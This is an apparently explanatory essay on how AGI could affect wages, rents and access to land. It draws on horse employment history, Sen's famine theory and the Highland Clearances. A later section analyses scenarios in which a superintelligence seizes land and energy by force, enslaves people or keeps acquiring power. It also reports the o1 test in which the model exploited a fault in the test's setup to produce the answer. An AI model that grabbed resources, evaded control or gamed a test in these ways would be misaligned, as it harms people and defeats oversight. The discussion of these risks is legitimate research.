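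The LessWrong essay uses an example to explain why comparative advantage did not help horses. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or do 5 ton-miles of haulage (moving one ton five miles), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing because it gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can do 10 more ton-miles. If haulage earns 10 cents a ton-mile, using the horse brings in an extra $1 a day. But if the horse costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

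Another explanation, from the blogger Sherrinford, is that the theory never applied to horses. Ricardo's two countries gain from trade because either can refuse a bad bargain and live on its own production. Horses did not own themselves and could not refuse, so their owners decided whether they were worth keeping. People own themselves, but this gives limited protection to workers without land or savings, who may have no way to live if they refuse a low wage.

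In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Charles Dillon argues that if AI labour were cheap enough and easy enough to multiply, the market-clearing wage, at which everyone who wants a job can find one, should in theory approach zero.

An important weakness of the comparison with horses is that people might do better than horses did. As tractors spread, the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which should have helped horses keep their jobs. In a comment on *learning more from horse employment history*, its author suggests that other costs, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, did not fall in the same way. The author accepts that AGI could cut the cost of living more broadly than tractors cut the cost of keeping a horse.

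But tractors did not need hay, so replacing horses with them reduced the demand for land to grow feed. AI capital could instead increase the demand for the land and energy that support people. Barnett's long-run argument requires both that workers' earnings fall below the cost of their upkeep and that machines make that upkeep more expensive. The history of horses shows only that the first can happen.

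### Tabarrok's reply

Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote *AGI will not make labor worthless*, answered the comparison between workers and horses in a second post. He argues that people, unlike horses, can use technology and capital. Farmers can drive tractors, and they still make a living although food has become very cheap, because each of them now produces so much. He adds that people own the AI systems and will spend part of the income from them on things that other people make. When farming and transport became mechanised, hardly any of the extra income went to services that horses could provide.

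He also points out that workers have faced growing competition from other people for centuries. Wages rose anyway, because technology and capital grew faster than the number of workers.

Tabarrok does not claim that high wages are certain. AI could make the things people produce so abundant that their prices fall faster than people's productivity rises. He would be particularly worried if robots improved rapidly while AI's general intelligence stalled, because robots would then take many jobs without producing much new technology or income.

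The ability to use technology protects people only if the technology needs a user. A farmer with a tractor produces far more than a farmer without one, but the farmer adds little if the tractor can drive itself. In a toy model from the comments on *learning more from horse employment history*, people become obsolete if technology that helps workers improves by 1–2% a year while full automation improves by 10% or more. They could keep their jobs if the technology that helps them improved quickly enough. Tabarrok's argument from ownership also leaves out people who own nothing.

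### How replaceable people would be

Tabarrok disagrees with Barnett mainly about whether AI would be a perfect substitute for people. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if an employer can exchange them at the same rate in every job. To be a perfect substitute, an AI that does the work of ten programmers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. If it could replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people could specialise in economics, and more AI would increase how much each person could produce.

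The elasticity of substitution measures how readily employers switch between two kinds of worker when their relative pay changes. It is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok cites research that puts it just under 2 for high-skilled and low-skilled people, and thinks AI is unlikely to be a closer substitute for people than people are for each other.

We can put this into Barnett's formula by replacing the simple sum of people and AI with a mixture that has an elasticity of substitution s. If the number of people stays the same while the mixture and capital both grow by a factor x, the human wage changes by a factor of x^(1/s − c) in output and x^(1/s − 1) in land. For a hundredfold expansion with c at 0.1, this gives:

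| Elasticity of substitution | Wage in output | Wage in land |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (Barnett's case) | 63% of old level | 1% of old level |
| 10 | Unchanged | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3 times old level | 10% |
| 1 | 63 times old level | Unchanged |

With imperfect substitution, the wage measured in output falls only if the elasticity is above 10. At an elasticity of 2, workers could buy more than six times as much of most things, but their wage measured in land would still fall by 90%. The worker who could once rent 300 acres could then rent 30, which is still plenty for food. The worker who could once rent 6 acres could rent 0.6, slightly less than one person needs at the British farmer's yields. Tabarrok's objection therefore answers most of the claim about wages in general, but is less reassuring about poor people's access to land.

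The elasticity may also change as AI improves. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough but not work between rows of growing crops. A 1915 sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. The Farmall tractor of 1924 could do much of that work, and rubber tyres later helped tractors take over haulage too, though most American farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor. Similarly, if the elasticity between AI and people were 2 in the early years, it might not stay there.

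A different objection to Barnett is that AI should count as capital, like power looms and lorries. In his formula, more capital raises wages. But those machines raised wages partly because somebody still had to run them. A system that does the whole job without an operator adds to the supply of labour, even if its owner records it as capital. Barnett's definition of AGI assumes such systems for every job. If people stayed necessary in some essential jobs, more AI could raise their wages, as looms and lorries did.

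### Whether land would stay essential and innovation would slow

Barnett's formula also assumes that land always receives the same share of income, c. If c were 0.02 instead of 0.1, a hundredfold expansion would lower the wage measured in output by only 9%. The wage measured in land would still fall to 1% of its old level, although land would be a much smaller expense to begin with.

In reality, land's share could change. If taller buildings, indoor farms and desert solar plants can easily replace farmland and building sites, the share will shrink and the scarcity of land will matter less. If they cannot, the share will grow as AI expands. Korinek and Stiglitz find that growth then eventually depends on innovations that get more out of each unit of land. In a related paper on AI and economic growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to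 improve." If energy were harder to expand than land, the argument would apply to energy instead.

Barnett's assumption that innovation will eventually slow is hard to reject over a very long period. He calculates that if productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But this doesn't establish whether innovation will slow within 20 or 100 years. Physical limits also apply to the number of AI workers, so wages depend on whether innovation or the growth of AI labour slows first. If AI labour stopped growing early, whether because of a lasting chip shortage like the one Smith hopes for or for another reason, wages might never fall that far.

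Technology can improve much more slowly than AI labour grows and still keep wages steady in terms of output. With perfect substitutes and c at 0.1, if labour and capital both grew by 30% a year, technology would have to improve by only about 2.7% a year. Keeping food affordable is harder, because the land that a wage can rent shrinks as fast as labour grows, and at 30% a year labour grows 100-fold in less than 18 years. Rich workers could get by for a while by spending more of their income on food. A worker who could only just afford enough land at the start would need food yields per acre to rise by 30% a year too.

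## The view that the outcome depends on who owns the scarce inputs

When a developer outbids a tenant farmer for a field, the money goes to the field's owner. If demand from AI keeps raising the price of land and power connections, their owners will become richer. Falling wages need not make them poor, as long as their property rights last. On this view, the people in danger are those who have only their labour to sell.

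### An owner and a tenant

Suppose that two households each earn $40,000 a year and live in identical houses, which rent for $10,000. One household rents its house and the other owns it outright. Data centres then come to the area and push up rents, while a similar house in another county still costs $10,000. Ignoring taxes and repairs, this is what each household has left after paying for housing:

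| Local rent | Tenant who stays | Owner who stays | Owner who lets the house and moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| $45,000 | Cannot pay | $40,000 | $75,000 |

If both households lose their jobs when the rent is $45,000, the owner can still let the house, move away and live on $35,000 a year, while the tenant has nothing to live on.

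Owning a home protects a household against rising housing costs, but not against more expensive food or electricity. To profit from rising land prices, a household has to own more land than it uses or be willing to leave. Tenants can escape higher rents by moving, but only while there are cheaper places with work.

### A model in which automation can lower rents

Song Zichen of City University of Hong Kong argues that automation need not raise rents. The model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* has an automated good that becomes cheaper as AI improves, a good in fixed supply, such as land, and a general resource that people can consume directly or turn into the automated good.

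Households first decide how much to spend on the automated good. They then divide what is left between land and direct consumption in a fixed proportion. Total land rent is therefore

R = k × (M − E)

where M is the total amount of the general resource, E is spending on the automated good, and k is what people spend on land for each unit of the resource they consume directly. Suppose M is 100 and k is 1. If E is 40, rent is 60. If E falls to 20, rent rises to 80, because people have more left to bid for land. If E rises to 60, rent falls to 40.

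Cheaper automated goods could move E in either direction. If AI halves the cost of making a film and people watch as many as before, spending on films halves. If they watch three times as many, spending rises by half. In the model, the direction depends on the curvature of demand, which measures how fast an extra unit loses value as people consume more. At a curvature of 1, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit. At 1.8 the value falls by more than two-thirds, and at 0.6 by about a third.

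Song simulated a 100,000-fold increase in productivity at each of these curvatures. The starting and final prices below come from solving the paper's equation:

| Curvature | Spending on the automated good | Land price at start | Land price at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Rises | 3.77 | 0.05 | −3.716 |
| 1 | Stays the same | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 1.8 | Falls | 2.78 | 9.91 | +7.131 |

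Even at a curvature of 1.8, the price rises less than fourfold. The total resource is fixed at 10 units per person, so the price could not go above 10 if automated goods were free.

A higher rent does not necessarily hurt the tenant in this model. Suppose two households start with 50 units of the resource each, and one of them owns all the land. When their combined spending on the automated good falls from 40 to 20, each household has 40 units left instead of 30. The tenant spends half of that on land, so its rent rises from 15 to 20. The tenant still gets a quarter of the land for this, and its other consumption also rises from 15 to 20. The landowner's other consumption rises from 45 to 60.

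The tenant in the earlier example became poorer because the higher bids came from outsiders, whose money the tenant did not share. In Song's model, rents rise only because households themselves have more to spend. To judge how a rise in rent affects tenants, we therefore need to know whose spending caused it.

In the model, spreading land more evenly can also increase inequality. Suppose one household has 75% of the purchasing power and 25% of the land, and the other has the reverse. If k is 1, each can afford half of the land and half of the other consumption. Dividing the land equally would raise the first household's share of both to 62.5%. Land reform reduces inequality most where the same people hold both the land and the purchasing power.

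Owning scarce chips might not pay forever. In one of Song's simulations, technology keeps raising the output of a fixed stock of computing equipment, and the income from owning it falls from 64.28 to almost zero. If the equipment's output instead has a hard limit, and demand stays high enough to reach it, the income rises from 445.50 to 606.53.

A major limit of the model is that making the automated good requires no land. It therefore leaves out data centres and solar farms bidding against households for land, which is how people fear AI could price them out. If AI production used land, higher spending on automated goods could raise rents, the opposite of the model's result.

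The paper is also an unreviewed manuscript. It derives its main results mathematically, illustrates them with simulations and uses no real-world data. It discloses extensive use of AI in the derivations, code and drafting, and states that the human authors still have to check all the proofs. The unchecked proofs are less of a concern for the rent formula, which is simple enough to verify by hand, than for the paper's other results. Even if every proof is correct, the paper shows only that automation need not raise rents, and it doesn't estimate whether rents will rise or fall.

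### Whether capital would take nearly all income

Land is only one source of income besides work. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, use "capital" for everything productive other than labour, including hammers, microchips, houses and land. They argue that under full automation, almost all income would eventually go to the owners of capital.

Trammell and Patel build on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. This kept capital's share of income in developed countries between 20% and 40%. But if robots can use the hammers, more capital might not make labour more valuable.

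The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour determines how much this matters. If it is s, and capital per worker grows by a factor x, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes by a factor of x^((s − 1)/s). Starting from a capital share of 40%, a hundredfold increase in capital per worker gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share of income | Labour's share of income |
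|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 87% | 13% |
| Infinite | 98.5% | 1.5% |

Most estimates put the elasticity below 1 today. Trammell and Patel expect AI to push it above 1.

If this view is right, access to scarce inputs would depend heavily on who owns capital, and few people own much of it. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of household-owned public stock, the next 9% hold 39%, and the poorer half hold 1%.

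Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. For income before redistribution, it is now 0.42 in the United States. The highest recorded figure for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The essay suggests that full automation could raise the coefficient to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich continued to save more and earn more on their savings, it would keep rising.

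The essay also doubts that owning a home would protect people. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but a cheap house is no use for making robots, chips or energy. Much of its value comes from the building or from being near other people, and the essay expects both to matter less. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The homeowner in the earlier example was lucky that AI developers wanted the land where the house stood.

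Natural resources other than urban land now earn only about 5% of the world's income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, but think it may stay low for a long time. Until then, shares in AI companies might protect a family much better than farmland would. Poor countries could not rely on their minerals either, since foreigners already own much of the developing world's natural resources, including about half of South Africa's.

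### Albrecht's reply

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, perhaps to 70% or 80%. He objects to the claim that it will approach 100%, which he says requires one of two extreme conditions.

One possibility is that capital and labour are perfect substitutes, so people have no comparative advantage in any task. Even then, a worker in Restrepo's model always earns what the equivalent computing power would produce, and labour's share of income approaches zero only because computing power keeps growing. Albrecht therefore goes too far in saying that labour would be worthless however much capital there was.

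The other condition is that people keep adding capital faster than labour for ever. They will do so only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and give its owner a return for saving rather than spending. Suppose AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, and savers want a return of 3%. A new machine must then earn at least 33% of its price every year, no matter how many machines already exist. If new machines earn less than that, investors stop adding them and labour keeps some share of income.

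Rapid progress in AI makes it easier to replace workers, but it also makes existing machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht accepts that robots building robots could lower the cost of new machines and make endless growth more likely. But he argues that the lower cost would have to outweigh obsolescence at every stage, and that a need for land would also eventually reduce returns.

If scarce land stops capital from growing, tenants would not necessarily benefit. His model divides all income between workers and the owners of capital, but in this case much of the income could go to landowners instead of workers, as Korinek and Stiglitz found.

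Labour's share of income also does not measure how well workers live. If the economy were twenty times as large, workers would earn more than four times as much from a 13% share as they would from 60% of today's economy. Trammell and Patel themselves note that wages could be very high after full automation. Whether a worker could still afford a home and food would depend on how fast those prices rose compared with wages, which the dispute over labour's share does not settle.

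The two sides also disagree about taxing capital. Trammell and Patel recommend a global, progressive tax on capital, although they expect it to slow growth. Albrecht argues that workers would bear much of the cost during the transition. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax, a 50% tax means that machines must earn 10% before tax. Investors would therefore build fewer machines, which would lower wages. This objection weakens as labour's share of income shrinks, because there is less wage income to lose and more capital income to redistribute.

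A land tax avoids this problem because nobody can respond by making less land. But it cannot raise more than the land earns, so it would bring in little as long as natural resources receive 5% of income. It could raise much more if AI made land the main bottleneck.

### Whether owners would still need workers' savings

Even if workers lose income, the owners of AI might need them as investors. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings help pay for automation, so automation could reduce its own funding by cutting wages. They use "breakaway" for the point at which savings from capital and AI labour alone can pay for further automation.

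Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 and further automation requires investment of 30. Owners receive 60 and save 40% of it, which provides 24. Workers receive 40 and save 15%, which provides the other 6. If automation raises the owners' income to 80, they save 32 and can fund the investment without the workers' savings, even if total output has fallen to 95.

Edhan and Hellman find that labour income can rise or fall when breakaway occurs, depending on how easily AI labour replaces people. Breakaway therefore does not necessarily make workers poor, but it gives owners one less reason to care whether workers become poor.

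### How people can starve when there is enough food

People can go without an essential good even when there is no shortage of it. In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) defined starvation as some people not having enough food, rather than there not being enough food. He explained it through entitlements, meaning the goods a person can legally obtain with what they own. A farmer can eat the crop, but a labourer has to buy food with wages. Labourers can therefore starve even after a good harvest if they lose their jobs or if food prices rise faster than their wages.

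Sen's main example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people according to Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*. The Second World War had reached Bengal's border after the fall of Burma. Sen, quoted in *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, describes military and civil construction on an unprecedented scale, which the authorities paid for largely by printing money. In his 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, Sen calls the result a "boom famine". People in Calcutta and other towns benefited from the boom and could pay more for food, while much of the rural labouring class did not.

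Suppose a farm labourer's daily wage buys 3 kilograms of rice and the family needs 2. If the price of rice doubles and the wage rises by a fifth, the wage buys only 1.8 kilograms, so the family goes hungry even though nobody has lost a job and the harvest is the same.

Tenant farmers who paid rent with part of the crop were safer in this respect. Sen notes that these sharecroppers owned no more land than labourers, but received food directly and did not have to buy it at the new price. Barbers and weavers faced the same danger as labourers. A claim to the food itself protected people, and they could have one without owning land.

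Whether Bengal had enough food is disputed. According to *Professor Sen's version*, a critical account of his work, Sen claimed that more food was available in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, by the same critic, instead attributes the rise in rice prices to a crop failure. If the critic is right, Bengal is a poor example of a famine without a shortage. But a shortage alone would not explain why some groups starved while others could still buy food. Sen also found no significant decline in food per head in the Ethiopian famine of 1973 or the Bangladesh famine of 1974.

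A boom can harm people who do not share in it. If AI construction made some groups much richer, their spending could raise the price of food even if data centres took no farmland. Sen also shows that ownership and work are not the only protections. He argued that without social security, unemployment in Britain and America would have caused widespread starvation around 1980.

### The Highland Clearances

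From the late eighteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands removed thousands of tenant families to make room for sheep, because commercial sheep farmers could pay much higher rents than families who grew oats and kept a few cattle. Many tenants believed, as the villagers in Madagascar did about their forest, that generations of occupation gave their clan a right to the land, but the law recognised the landlord as owner.

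The clearances on the Sutherland estate in the far north are among the best known. Karl Marx, a critic of the landowners, wrote in 1867 that the estate had driven out 15,000 people between 1814 and 1820 and divided the land into 29 sheep farms, which soon held 131,000 sheep. Later historians have generally put the number of people lower, but still in the thousands. By Marx's account, the evicted families received 6,000 acres of waste land on the coast, which had previously earned the estate nothing, at an average rent of 2 shillings and 6 pence an acre, or £750 a year in total.

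An invented example shows why ownership mattered. Suppose 30 families live in a glen, and each produces food worth £20 a year and pays £2 in rent. A sheep farmer offers the landlord £200 a year for the whole glen. Each family could earn £14 a year on the coast, so none would pay more than £6 in rent to stay. Together they would offer at most £180, so the landlord accepts the sheep farmer's £200.

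| | Before | Sheep, landlord owns the glen | Sheep, families own the glen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's income | £60 | £200 | None |
| Income per family | £18 | £14 | £20.67 |
| Total income | £600 | £620 | £620 |

The move to sheep raises total income by £20 whoever owns the glen. If a landlord owns it, the families lose £120 between them and the landlord gains £140. The landlord could compensate them in full and still gain £20, but does not have to. If the families owned the glen, each would have £20 a year before the change, and they could let the land to the sheep farmer and be slightly better off.

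## The view that a powerful AI would take resources instead of buying them

If the Highland families had owned their glen, the sheep farmer would have had to pay them, because the courts would have upheld their title. But a title protects its owner only from those who can be forced to respect it. Some researchers expect that nobody could enforce a title against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, including strategy and technology. If such an AI gave no weight to human welfare, it might take land and energy without paying, from owners as easily as from tenants.

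### Why almost any goal calls for resources

An AI could seek more land or energy without having a hostile goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have a drive to acquire resources, among other drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained that more space, time, energy and matter would help with almost any goal, and that a system would have no built-in reason to care whom it hurt in getting them.

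*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. According to the paper, more computing power would help the robot, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also have a reason to act quickly, because it could then use the resources for longer and stop others from using them first.

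In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. In his best-known example, an AI that runs a factory aims to make as many paperclips as possible and turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. An AI with a more modest goal might also keep taking resources. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018) recounts Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check.

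Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An AI with no easy way to gather resources might not think it worthwhile, and one with equally powerful rivals might find that they had already taken everything within reach. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses decision theory to analyse the thesis and concludes that it contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. That seems fair, since we can know that land would be useful to an AI without knowing how much it would spend or risk to get it.

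### A model of an AI that is indifferent to people

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, one of which we can think of as the place where people live. At each step, the AI chooses what to do in each region. Its actions can use up resources or produce more of them, and it can take an action only if it has the resources the action requires. When it stops, its score is

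U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

where each term depends only on the final state of one region. The AI is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "cheap lunch" for a plan that returns any resources it borrows and produces some extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the AI is indifferent to the human region, and a cheap lunch there would supply resources that let it score higher in other regions than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then extracts resources from the human region. The proof compares any plan that leaves the region alone with the plan that uses the cheap lunch. The human region adds the same amount to the score under both plans, and the rest of the score is higher under the second.

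They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The AI can burn a digit, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Suppose the human region is 0110, another region is 0000, and the AI's goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the second region. It burns all four human digits, leaving that region as XXXX, and uses the energy to change the other region to 1111.

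An AI that cared about the human region might still not save it. If the AI also wanted 1s there, it would change the digits to 1 or burn them, leaving at most a single 0, so people who wanted 0110 would not get it. To protect people, the AI would have to care about the things that matter to them.

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AI systems would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI could use both the asteroids and the Earth. Anyone who claims it would spare the Earth has to show that stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. They doubt this, because each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds roughly another 100 million joules.

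The proof also extends to an AI that cares slightly about the human region. Suppose the AI can make 100 paperclips without the region's resources and 103 with them. If the difference between the best and worst outcomes for the region matters to it as much as 2 paperclips, it still takes the resources. If the difference matters as much as 5, the proof no longer applies, and the AI might leave people alone.

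The model's AI plans perfectly, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could. They also acknowledge that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that a "cheap lunch" exists, so the harder question is whether taking resources from people would gain the AI more resources than it used up.

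### A buyer and a taker

The invented acre from earlier is worth $6,000 as a farm and $60,000 in AI use. A buyer has to pay the farmer at least $6,000. A taker pays only the cost of force, which includes overcoming resistance and any punishment that follows. If force costs $1,000, the two behave differently:

| Conversion cost | Most a buyer could pay the farmer | Does a buyer convert? | Taker's gain | Does a taker convert? |
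|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $20,000 | Yes | $19,000 | Yes |
| $55,000 | $5,000 | No | $4,000 | Yes |
| $70,000 | Nothing | No | −$11,000 | No |

At a conversion cost of $40,000, the acre stops being a farm whether it is bought or taken, but only the buyer pays for it. At $55,000, the taker converts land that a buyer would leave alone. This is wasteful even by market standards, because it destroys a farm worth $6,000 to gain $5,000 and spends another $1,000 on force.

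If taking the easy site by force cost $8,000, an AI that wanted it would do better to pay the farmer $6,000. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise conclude that a powerful AI would trade with people only while it gained more from trading than from taking.

People disagree about how much force would cost an AI. Matthew Barnett argues that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but has little reason to, because even a small war would cost more than it gained. He thinks an AI would face similar costs, since people would fight back and other AI systems might stop trusting it. His critics reply that a superintelligence could design microscopic machines that killed everyone before anyone could respond, at almost no cost. For the acre with a conversion cost of $55,000, the critics are right only if force costs less than $5,000. Nobody can measure that cost yet, because no such system exists.

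### Whether the Earth is too small to matter

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2024 against a popular reason for optimism, that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would not bother with the Earth. He imagined an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could still reach the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Yudkowsky's point was that the AI would not necessarily leave the gap just because the loss was small, as Arnault would not necessarily give someone $77 just because he would never miss it.

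People might hope to earn their sunlight by trading. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault would have to want the biscuit and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to use the Earth's sunlight to make something the AI valued more than anything it could make with that sunlight itself. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could gain from trade with Native Americans but did not necessarily value Native Americans' labour more than the land.

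The main objection, made by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that the AI might care about people a little. The gap in the collectors would lose it so little energy that very little concern would be enough. If the AI's score rose in proportion to the energy it collected, it would leave the gap as long as it valued people's survival at more than one 2.2-billionth of everything else it wanted. Arnault himself has given about $100 million to charity, by one reader's estimate.

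Yudkowsky answers that rich people give to causes they have chosen, and humanity would be only one of countless things an AI could spend a tiny share of its wealth on. Another reader objected that humanity differs from other causes because people already exist and built the AI. An AI must also decide what happens to them, whereas Arnault can ignore a stranger. These points make it more plausible that an AI would have some concern for people, but they do not show that it would. Yudkowsky was disputing only the claim that the size of the solar system would keep people safe without any such concern, and his argument against that claim succeeds.

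It is also uncertain how much an AI would have to care about people to spare the Earth. It might have to give up more than the lost sunlight, because it would also forgo the planet's raw materials and have to keep the collectors' waste heat from warming the planet. It might give up less if it wanted only to keep people alive. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing their food in fields takes far more.

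Yudkowsky also assumes that at least one superintelligence would try to use all the sunlight, instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He expects companies to build such systems because persistence is profitable. As evidence, he cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a fault in the test's set-up, used it to start the program and made it output the answer. The test shows that training can produce a system that finds unexpected ways to finish a task, but o1 did not keep gathering resources afterwards.

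An AI whose goal could be fully satisfied, however, might stop taking resources once it had achieved that goal. HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, learned only to maximise its chance of winning, and it often takes a slow route once victory is certain. Its developers found this behaviour hard to train away. But a single AI without such a limit could still take the sunlight, unless people or other AI systems stopped it.

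### Gans's argument that an AI might limit itself

The economist Gans accepts that an AI might benefit from taking resources, but questions whether it would choose to acquire the power to do so. He begins with a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI starts with no power and has to spend resources to gain it.

Suppose three groups of people hold 10 units of resources each. The AI can get the weakest group's resources without using any of its own, perhaps by persuading the group to hand them over. It would have to use 4 units to overpower the second group and another 12 to overpower the strongest. It stops after the second group, with 20 − 4 = 16 units, because going on would leave it with only 30 − 16 = 14. If overpowering the strongest group took 8 units instead of 12, the AI would take everything and end up with 18. At this stage of the argument,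 people are safe only if overpowering them would use up more resources than the AI would gain.

Gans then assumes that an AI cannot make itself more powerful directly and has to create a specialist AI whose goal is to accumulate power. The specialist would become stronger than its creator and would not share its interest in paperclips. The paperclip AI would then face the same problem with the specialist that people face with the paperclip AI. If it can make 100 paperclips from steel that it buys, but would lose all its steel to the specialist, it is better off never switching the specialist on. It would still create AIs to do research, because they could not seize anything.

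Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could avoid this by giving the specialist the goal of handing over what it seized. He thinks the specialist might never be sure that it had enough power or had finished its work, so it might keep accumulating power at its creator's expense. The AI that keeps counting its million paperclips has the same problem.

The argument fails if an AI can improve itself without changing its goals, and Gans leaves open whether it can. An AI might also gain power by running more copies of itself. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that digital code can be copied perfectly and at no cost. According to *Rational agents have universal drives*, an AI would still have reason to be cautious, because each copy would be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of the other copies' commitment. But this risk is much smaller than that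 of creating a stronger agent with different goals.

His result also does not rule out people building an AI to accumulate power. A government might do so for military purposes, and it would not need a paperclip AI to agree.

Gans concludes that an AI that limited itself would get all its resources through voluntary trade, so it could not make people worse off. That conclusion is too strong, because an AI that paid for everything could still price out tenants and others who own no land.

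### Thompson's argument that a powerful AI would hold back

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that already has the power to take and gives no weight to human welfare. It makes paperclips, for which it needs zinc, and people own the zinc. He asks what would stop it from taking everything, and makes people's position weaker in each of four cases. The payoffs below are invented, but follow the order he gives them:

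| Situation | What the AI can gain | When it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish it | Theft without punishment 8; trade 5; theft with punishment −3 | Punishment costs people less than the theft |
| People can flee to rival AIs | Taking everything: 10 now, then 2 a year; taking some: 6 a year | A payoff next year is worth at least half as much as one now |
| One AI rules everyone | Taking everything: 10 now, then 2 a year; taxing people: 6 a year | Same as above |
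| The AI has only one chance to take | Trade 6; ignoring people 3; robbing people who make only what they need 1 | Goods that arrive later are worth at least half as much as goods now |

In the first case, the threat of punishment has to be credible. If people would lose 10 from a theft and 4 from recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do both. The AI expects this, so it trades. If they would lose 15 from responding, they will put up with the theft, so the AI steals.

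In the second case, no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control other areas. If the AI takes everything, some people move away and take part of their zinc production with them. Let d be the value to the AI of receiving something next year, as a fraction of its value now. The AI takes only some of the zinc if

d × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

which means that d must be at least 0.5. Each AI then has a reason to take less than it could, because it would lose people to its rivals.

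The same formula applies when people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler who expects to stay in power has an "encompassing interest" in how much the subjects produce. If the AI takes everything, people have less reason to make zinc the next year. A tax leaves them enough to make more production worthwhile. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would have reason to feed them, educate them and give them medical care if this raised their output over time.

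Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed building short-sighted AI, which might be less inclined to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a short-sighted AI that did become powerful would take everything at once.

In the last case, the AI has no future relationship with people to protect. If people produced a lot of zinc, the AI would take it all. But they can produce only what they need, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. The AI can then get more zinc only by paying for it in advance. The deal is worth 6 to the AI, but the zinc arrives later, so discounting by d = 0.5 reduces its value to 3, the same as ignoring people. People keep their promise because the AI would seize the little they had if they took the payment and produced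 nothing.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future. This usefully corrects the idea that any sufficiently powerful AI would immediately take everything. However, three of the four cases depend on the AI wanting something that people have not yet produced.

### A ruler with a better use for the land

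Suppose people produce 10 a year and need 4 of it to stay alive. A ruler who wants them to survive can take at most 6 a year. But people also occupy land and use energy, and the AI could use these inputs itself:

| Yearly yield in AI use | Yearly cost of conversion | What the AI gains by converting | Most it could take in tax | Are people worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
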